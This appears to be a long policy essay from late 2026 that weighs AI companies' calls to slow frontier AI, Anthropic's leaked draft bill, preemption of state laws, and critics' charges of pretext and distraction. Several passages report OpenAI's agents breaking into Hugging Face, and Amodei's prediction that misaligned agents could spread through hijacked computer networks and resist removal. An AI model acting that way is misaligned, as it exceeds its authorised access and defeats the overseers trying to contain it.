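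In its June framework, Anthropic suggested an option between an unchecked official and a slow trial. In cases of imminent catastrophe, the government could impose a remedy at once, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would limit abuse almost as well as the draft does and stop a dangerous model sooner. The rival FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary issue emergency orders.

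Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the draft bill's procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. American safety officials must ask a court to stop such a danger, but the judge can order a temporary halt before hearing from the employer. Zvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that even this is too slow for AI, because some AI mistakes can never be undone. But he welcomes a clause that would let the court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release.

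### The override of state laws

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino says it would also preserve people's right to sue for harm under state common law. But Hashim reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

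Replacing several sets of disclosure rules with a single federal set could save developers some paperwork without making anyone less safe, if it were at least as strict. The ban on state suspensions is much harder to connect to the danger. If the federal government failed to act against a dangerous model, a state court would be one of the few remaining ways to stop it. A narrower clause could have protected developers from conflicting state orders by letting a federal judge review each one quickly.

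The override also has no apparent end. Hashim points out that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. The evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. By contrast, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the US House of Representatives, defines an assessment as a review by a licensed organisation.

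In June Anthropic had written that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. It also recommended standards for evaluators and ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's law, who concluded that by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not override any state law.

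The draft sets careful rules on the burden of proof and less restrictive measures for when the government wants to stop a company, but not for when the company wants to escape a state's law. Zvi infers that Anthropic fears rules against itself more than it fears a government unable to control everyone else. The mismatch with the June framework is the kind of evidence that counted against Ross. But Anthropic had just been through a suspension, and a company may sincerely fear both AI and the officials who would regulate it. Cimino says some members of Congress won't pass a safety law unless it limits what states can do, so the company may simply have been bargaining.

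On 18 October Cimino conceded that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating developers' ability to shut models down. He also offered to reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic should get some credit if it makes these changes, though it offered them only after the draft leaked.

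### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, groups it with the voluntary, industry-led safeguards the administration prefers.

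The Accord does not exempt anyone from state law, but it has no legal force either. A developer that skipped an evaluation would break the law under Anthropic's draft, but would only break a promise under the Accord. A company that cites its signature as a reason to override state laws is therefore offering the public nothing enforceable to replace them.

### Teachout's argument

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, objects to special rules for AI altogether. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies are using the prospect of catastrophe to escape ordinary law, citing their requests for preemption, their own regulator, and immunity from antitrust law. She thinks that if companies announce they may build illegally dangerous products, the government should enforce and strengthen existing law and add new safety laws.

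She suggests three reasons for the requests. The technology industry is used to legal protection, because Section 230 has shielded internet companies from many lawsuits since 1996. Experts in forecasting AI risks often know little about law. And immunity could be worth trillions of dollars. Only the third reason would make the warnings a pretext, so most of her argument would stand even if every executive were sincere.

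Teachout believes that liability deters companies from building dangerous products, partly because investors won't fund a product that could bring ruinous lawsuits. Liability made cars safer, she writes, and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens, because a company that captures one federal agency will not have captured the other enforcers. This is a strong objection to giving the Commerce Department sole power to seek a suspension.

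Deterrence works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell made this point in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would save society five times as much. Shavell adds that some wrongdoers escape lawsuits because nobody can trace the harm to them, which could easily happen with an engineered disease. Damages also can't bring back the dead. Investors have also been less cautious than Teachout predicts, since they have kept funding AI companies whose founders warn of human extinction.

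But courts can also apply ordinary law before harm occurs. Zvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Such an order doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for a disaster. Anthropic's draft would probably make such orders harder for states to get, while preserving lawsuits for compensation, which are least useful in a catastrophe.

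Some supporters of preemption also trust the courts. Hyperdimensional's 2025 proposal, *Be It Enacted*, relied on common law to compensate victims and would have barred states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. Anyone who makes liability the main safeguard, as this proposal does, has to answer Shavell's objection. Teachout relies on liability less because she also wants new safety laws.

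### Rules that work whatever the motive

A legislator who can't tell whether a company is sincere can write the exemption so that the company's sincerity matters less. The simplest protection is an expiry date. An override of state laws, for example, could end after two years unless Congress voted to renew it. If it ended, the state laws would apply again. A company with a good case would lose little, because it could return to Congress with two more years of evidence.

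The people who benefit from the exemption should not control its renewal. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979.

Putting the burden of proof on the claimant also helps. A company that wants Congress to override a state law should have to identify the provision it can't accept and show what it costs. Blocking a model is more complicated, because the government makes the claim while the developer holds the evidence. Commerce could therefore face a lighter burden for an initial two-week halt, after which a judge would have to confirm the order. In the meantime, the developer would have to hand over its test results and logs. If it refused, the judge could draw conclusions from the refusal, much as the European Court did from Georgia's poor investigation. An official who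 only wanted to punish the company would lose in court after two weeks, and the law could forbid a second halt on the same evidence.

Confidential disclosure prevents a company from using secrecy to avoid review. In Anthropic's framework, evaluators would see the full risk reports, so they would know whether a company had removed instructions for a weapon or an embarrassing failure from the public version. They would have to protect trade secrets, but they could publish their concerns, including that the company had removed too much. This works only if evaluators are willing to displease the company. In June Anthropic suggested assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, and Cimino said in October that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

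## Applying the same checks to the critics

Legislators also hear from people who want to ban advanced AI, people who want no new rules, and companies that would lose sales in a slowdown. Most of them say time is short, and many accuse others of bad faith. The checks on evidence, gain, conduct and fit apply to these groups too.

### Campaigners for a pause or a ban

The best argument for a ban is that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose later, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make this argument, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If a regulator mistakenly approves a system that nobody can control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.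 In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

The campaigners rely mostly on evidence that others gathered, such as the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. That evidence shows that developers can't always contain their current agents, but not that a more capable system would destroy humanity. Ignorance about future models is a good reason for caution. But someone who says both that nobody can predict these systems and that they will certainly kill everyone needs a further argument for the second claim.

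Some campaigners have made personal sacrifices for their beliefs, as Kokotajlo did when he risked his equity. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

The bill does worse on fit. It sets a condition for ending its pause but no end date, and it sets neither for its ban. A court would also have to decide whether a system "surpasses" humans if it beats them at mathematics but fails at something else. A ban that lapsed after five years unless Congress renewed it would give the same protection while it was in force.

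### Who pays for AI safety advocacy

Much of the money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and ranks AI among the greatest dangers. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a leading funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy advertised fully funded fellowships, starting in 2022, to work on AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service makes similar placements. Its fellows have at times worked on policies that matter to effective altruists, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public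 Service* record $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $17.4 million came through three organisations that manage charitable funds for other donors, so the totals don't show whose money it was.

A philanthropist who pays for a fellowship makes no profit from it but may gain a sympathetic adviser in a legislator's office, which companies also want. Legislators should know who pays the people who brief them, whichever side those people are on.

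The funders may also have a stake in the companies' success. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant, and the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of these companies to donate heavily, and warns that the few existing advocacy groups have "every incentive to guard their turf". This interest might explain why a group preferred mild rules or criticised one company less, but it can't explain a campaign for a ban, which would wipe out much of the shares' value. Redwood was willing to correct OpenAI's account of the break-in, which counts in its favour.

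The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes a stronger accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Its evidence includes shared funders, donations to the same political committee, and an activist's membership in an effective altruist forum since 2015. But people who had sincerely worried about AI for years would also know each other, apply to the few funders who shared their worry, and react to the same break-in within days. To show premeditation, the newspaper would need something like a plan written before the break-in.

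### Opponents of regulation and the "hoax"

Opponents of regulation also make urgency claims. Wakefield's *Frontier Panic* (2026) argues that fear of AI has replaced fear of climate change and works the same way. In her account, experts declare a threshold, take charge of guarding it, and stop everyone else from finding out what lies beyond. She writes that new technologies develop when people can experiment freely, and that there is only a brief opening before rules harden. She considers "the loss of the frontier" the real apocalypse facing America.

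Emergency rules often outlast the emergency, so the worry is reasonable. But Wakefield doesn't estimate the burden any particular safeguard would impose. Her comparison with climate change does little to support her argument, because the planet is in fact warming and a resemblance between two warnings doesn't show whether either is true.

President Trump went further on 14 September 2026, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", blaming a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and saying that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He also warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. While denying that AI threatened humanity, Trump asserted a different threat. He named an enemy, said what America stood to lose, and used the danger to argue against new rules, so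 his posts were as much a securitizing move as any executive's speech.

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump would have to show that the people raising the alarm don't believe it. The resignations and Amodei's 2013 debate are evidence that at least some of them do. His claim about China combines two ideas. The first, that China might gain if America slowed down, is the race argument, and it can be true even if every warning is sincere. He gave no evidence for the second, that China might be behind the alarm. On the day of his posts, China's own spy chief warned that AI could endanger Communist Party rule, while its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". The first idea is also open to dispute. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), a scholar's article in The Conversation, argues that slower American progress would slow China as well.

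Trump also boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'". In June, it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models. He may mean that misuse is a real risk but an AI takeover isn't. If so, his disagreement with the companies is narrower than the word "hoax" suggests.

David Sacks calls the alarm "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but he has a better argument against the companies' proposals. In September he told them to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission or an exemption from antitrust law. He added that they had a selfish reason for caution, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. That may well be true, but a company has reason to fear such lawsuits only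 if such an attack is possible, so Sacks's point about motive assumes some of the danger that Trump denies.

### Sacks's investments

Sacks is a partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and he remained one while he advised the White House on AI from Trump's return to office until March 2026. In late 2025 the New York Times found that he had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, by the campaign group Public Citizen. Fortune (2025) reports that the Times concluded he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role, and that Sacks denied this.

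The number is less precise than it sounds. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* points out that 438 of the investments are in software or hardware firms that aren't necessarily AI companies but may market themselves that way. A count also doesn't measure value, and one stake in a frontier developer could be worth more than hundreds of small ones. Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo under which Sacks was selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. He says he gave up "hundreds of millions of dollars" in positions and that the job has cost him money.

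Estimating David Sacks's gain requires matching his holdings to the policy. In December 2025 he helped shape Trump's order against state AI laws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), states had passed more than 100 such laws, mostly about deepfakes or disclosure. Small software firms could save money if these laws disappeared, so Sacks probably stood to gain something. Laws that bind only frontier developers would barely affect those firms.

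Officials normally have to stay out of matters in which they have a financial interest, because nobody can see their motives. Sacks had ethics waivers exempting him from this rule. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called them "sham ethics waivers", while Sacks says the Office of Government Ethics approved them. When the Times published its findings, Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, replied that America's rivals were studying Sacks's every move "while Americans bicker". Benioff used an urgency claim to deflect scrutiny of Sacks's investments.

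Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants a pause in the pursuit of superintelligence, said Sacks's judgment troubled him more than his conflicts of interest. That is the right priority when assessing the December order, because its merits depend on whether state laws really slow developers down.

### Chip makers, investors and open-weight developers

Companies that oppose a slowdown can argue that rules written in a panic would suit the few developers who help write them. They can say those developers could then control a technology everyone needs, and that no competitor would be left to challenge them by the time the public noticed. Open-weight developers can add that anyone may inspect and modify their models. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a narrower claim on behalf of small firms, that a patchwork of state laws is "a startup killer".

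These companies have as much at stake as the ones they criticise. According to the Los Angeles Times, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Trump, during a phone call he took on stage, that alarm about AI had been excessive and that companies could choose to pace themselves. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if they trained fewer models. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, Huang's reassurance deserves the same scepticism as Amodei's alarm.

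Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, according to Reuters. That is twice the Brockmans' gift. The firm also has a stake in OpenAI, so Andreessen doesn't speak only for small companies. His argument is strongest against state laws that apply to firms of every size, and weak against California's law, which largely exempts small ones.

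Both sides of the debate over AI safety rules now have money behind them, so a campaigner for those rules can't discredit an opponent just by pointing to rich donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. The same week, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described "unusual power dynamics" in the spending.

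### Present harms and the charge of distraction

Other critics think everyone above is arguing about the wrong danger. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, points out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. If the harm is happening now, more people are hurt each month that legislators spend on hypothetical disasters.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and extinction has lowered safety standards. During the Cold War, they write, American institutions set limits on acceptable risk for nuclear power through public deliberation, despite a real arms race. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no agreed limit, so companies and safety organisations choose their own. The nuclear example is a good reply to the claim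 that a race leaves no time for standards. But the paper groups safety advocates who want to slow down with technologists who want faster military adoption, so it doesn't show that the advocates' warnings caused the lower standards.

These critics do well on fit. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026), for example, calls on governments to enforce accountability and reuse existing regulation, neither of which suspends anyone's rights. But scholars and campaign groups compete for grants and attention, and would gain if the public thought less about extinction.

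Many critics also say catastrophe talk is a deliberate distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril believes AI companies do something new by advertising a huge future danger, which makes present dangers look small and makes the companies seem like the only people able to handle the future one.

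Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in September, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks they probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

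But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and could have caused both the fear and the lobbying. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the investment boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the money and the fears followed. OpenAI was lobbying over the AI Act months before the extinction statement, and the version that became law in 2024 still regulates AI used in hiring. Von der Leyen may have had other reasons to weaken it, such as worry about European competitiveness. The comparison with tobacco is also difficult, because cigarette companies never told governments that their product might kill everyone. AI executives who say this about theirs invite bills like the one from Sanders and Casar.

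### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

If talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public, people who read about extinction should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

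One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

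The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 American | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | 4,800 American |
| AI's capability for existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability for immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
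| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and even if all the effects were zero, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June study didn't reproduce it. The 95% range for the June estimate, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. June participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

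The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which fear of extinction displaces other fears. But they tested only one short exposure, so they can't show what years of such headlines do. Hoes herself says in a University of Zurich press release only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### From survey answers to legislators' agendas

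A survey respondent can rate every risk 10 out of 10, but a legislature has limited time. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on superintelligence, only six remain for deepfakes, surveillance and everything else, even if every member worries about those as much as before. Lobbyists and donors also influence which hearings are held, and the experiment didn't include them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

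The effect could also be the opposite. Fear of catastrophe might persuade a legislature to create the committee, which might then take up deepfakes as well.

To find out, someone would have to count hearings, bills and enforcement budgets before and after talk of catastrophe increased, and compare legislatures that heard much of it with those that heard little. The evidence is mixed. Most of the state AI laws passed by December 2025 dealt with present-day issues, despite more than two years of warnings about extinction. In October 2026, weeks after Altman and Amodei spoke at the United Nations, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But Senate majority leader John Thune was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Nobody knows what the same politicians would have done without the warnings.

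Extinction may not be the best subject for getting attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. The study came before Coxon's resignation, after which AI's importance to voters rose as much in a week as in the whole previous year, according to the pollster David Shor, quoted by Zvi. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

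People on all sides of the AI debate now accuse others of causing a distraction. Trump's administration has attacked effective altruism for spreading "doom", and critics in Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, call those attacks a distraction from public concern about AI. Anyone who makes the accusation should say which hearing, law or budget was displaced, and by what.

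### When no evidence could count against the charge

Some critics say that a company lobbying for a rule is trying to capture the regulator, and say the same when it lobbies against one. Both acts can't be evidence of a pretext. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is using one, and expects it to support or oppose a bill with equal probability. If support would raise his estimate to 60%, opposition has to lower it to 40%, since

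0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

A listener who would go to 60% either way should have been at 60% already, and has learned nothing from the lobbying.

A more careful critic can still object to both kinds of lobbying. He might predict that the company will support rules that burden its competitors and oppose rules that burden itself. That prediction would be wrong if the company supported a law that burdened it more than anyone else.

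Luccioni and LaCroix argue that even protests against "AI" increase the power of the companies that sell it, by making it seem like a single powerful force. If warnings, promises and protests all help the companies, it is hard to imagine anything that wouldn't. But the claim can be tested, because it is about effects rather than motives. Their own paper includes some evidence against it, reporting that public opposition has led cities, states and Thailand to halt the construction of data centres, which the companies need.

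Trump's version has a similar problem. If people who leak a company's safety failures are traitors, each leak counts as further proof of the conspiracy, whatever the documents contain.

Defenders of the companies can make the same mistake when they interpret employees' silence. Zvi reports that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing extinction. He argues that they wouldn't do this if the warnings were marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. That discouragement counts against the idea that companies want as much alarm as possible. But a company that used fear as marketing would also want to control the message, so the silence is weaker evidence than he suggests. He should also say what he would have concluded if staff had talked freely.

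Charlie Bullock of LawAI did better by stating a test for his own criticism. On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law much stronger than his company's leaked draft. Bullock replied that Anthropic's past lobbying suggested it wanted as little democratic oversight as possible, and he predicted it would keep opposing strong laws. To change his mind, he said, Anthropic would have to put significant resources behind federal bills that carried out Amodei's proposals. He suggested that somebody write such a bill and ask the company to support or oppose it in public.

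His test would be even better if he specified a date, a sum of money and the provisions that make a bill "strong", so that neither side could change the criteria later. Other critics could commit to similarly specific tests.

| Charge | Evidence that should count against it |
|---|---|
| A developer warns of catastrophe to keep competitors out | It keeps supporting a law after an amendment removes its advantage |
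| Catastrophe talk distracts legislators from present harms | Laws and budgets for present harms grow as fast where such talk is common as where it is rare |
| The warnings are a hoax that helps China | Government evaluators confirm the dangers, and China restricts its own developers for the same reasons |
| Safety groups work for their funders | A group publicly opposes something its largest funder wants |
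| An official opposes rules to protect his investments | He sells the investments and still opposes the rules |

An insincere company may still pass such a test, so the critic should also check what its lobbyists asked for in private, once their emails or disclosure forms become public.

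## A full assessment of the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Employees and chief executives of AI companies had been calling for slower development for four months before Amodei's outline of 30 November, which Bullock wants to hold him to. Their calls combine a warning of catastrophe, an argument about China and a request for antitrust relief, so every check applies to them.

### What they asked for

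On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

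On 12 September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek coordination with China.

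Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

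Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises most of the requests below.

| Request | Source | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for slowing down if necessary | Employees' letter | None yet |
| Embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" | Both essays | New duty |
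| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Second essay | New duty |
| Independent tests, with government power to block a model | Second essay | New duty |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | Second essay | New duty |
| Safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing further | Second essay | New duty |
| Agreements between companies on the pace of development | First essay | Probably needs an antitrust exemption |

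Most of the package would restrict developers, including Anthropic. The exemption is a small part of it, and someone can reject the exemption and still support the rest.

### The danger

*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates the employees' letter into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good way to reduce the danger.

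Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The summer's break-ins are some evidence that automation would be dangerous, but not that a model could build its successor. In a passage quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says AI can't do this yet but "may be capable of it in the near future". The companies themselves produce most measurements of how much research the models do.

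The letter adds some evidence, since people who work on the models are well placed to know what the models can do. But we can't infer anything from it about colleagues who didn't sign. Signing was also fairly easy, because the letter required no immediate sacrifice and two of the largest employers endorsed it.

Amodei also predicted in September that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A year without such an attack would not refute the prediction, because he said only that it could happen. A government evaluator could test it better by checking whether an agent can spread through a simulated network and resist removal.

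Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if the fears proved overblown. Embedded evaluators fit that description and could also find out how close the companies are to automating research. A long slowdown needs stronger evidence than outsiders now have.

### Whether China leaves enough time

Amodei makes both kinds of urgency claim. He wants to slow down because of the danger, but he opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

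Amodei's own numbers are hard to reconcile. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November he put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If American developers slowed down by a year or two and Chinese developers didn't, China would take the lead. The plan therefore works only if China also slows down or tighter chip controls widen the gap. Amodei asks for both, but the companies control neither.

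The proposed waiting period is much shorter. Its effect depends on how quickly a developer can use one model to help build the next. For simplicity, the table assumes no progress during the wait.

| Time to build a successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |

A 60-day wait makes the slower developer take 1.5 times as long and the faster one three times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Still, a fixed wait suits the danger Amodei describes, because it has more effect as self-improvement speeds up.

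The wait also becomes riskier for a country that adopts it alone. If Chinese developers could build a new model every 30 days without a wait, they would produce six in half a year, while American developers with a 60-day wait would produce two. An American law could start with the wait and let the government shorten it if there was evidence that a foreign competitor was catching up. That evidence would have to be open to challenge, because otherwise any official could end the wait by claiming, without support, that China was catching up.

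### Who gains

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. The company and its founders sold stock at $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the offering and a private placement together raised over $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, Amodei and his six co-founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, and kept nearly all of their holdings.

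Writing in September about the first essay, Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. The argument has some force because Anthropic was, by Karpf's account, ahead of OpenAI, and a company in the lead gains from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order.

The second essay fits his argument less well. A regulator with power to block a model could block Anthropic's, and a waiting period would be the biggest setback for the developer whose models contribute most to its research, which may well be Anthropic. The essay also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, which would be strange in a plan to escape accountability.

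President Trump thinks the requests are suspicious for the opposite reason. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, commercial gain doesn't explain their support well. He may mean that the companies expect only weak rules. Legislators could test that by proposing strong rules and seeing whether the companies still support them.

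The listing changed Anthropic's financial position but not the danger. If the company had been using warnings to attract investors, it might have toned them down once it had the money. Amodei instead made his most demanding proposals. But the founders still stand to gain a lot from a higher share price, so this is only slight evidence in his favour.

### What Anthropic did

In the second essay, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. For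 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The Tech Trenches post gives good evidence that the delay happened, though it objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and named this as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits. The disclosure also came before the listing, so Anthropic did not invent the delay afterwards for good publicity.

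It is harder to estimate how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large share of Anthropic's lead. But smaller research projects continued, and the computers reserved for the training run may have had other uses. Anthropic wanted the time partly to stop thieves from copying its model, which would protect its shareholders as well as the public, so even an insincere company might accept some delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a pause all but forced by a break-in.

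Even so, six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. To gain one year, Anthropic and its competitors would each have to repeat the delay about nine times. Anthropic's own 14-day hold is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose. He can reasonably answer that a company that waits alone loses ground, while a law would bind everyone. That supports passing the law, but the 14-day hold is still not a large sacrifice.

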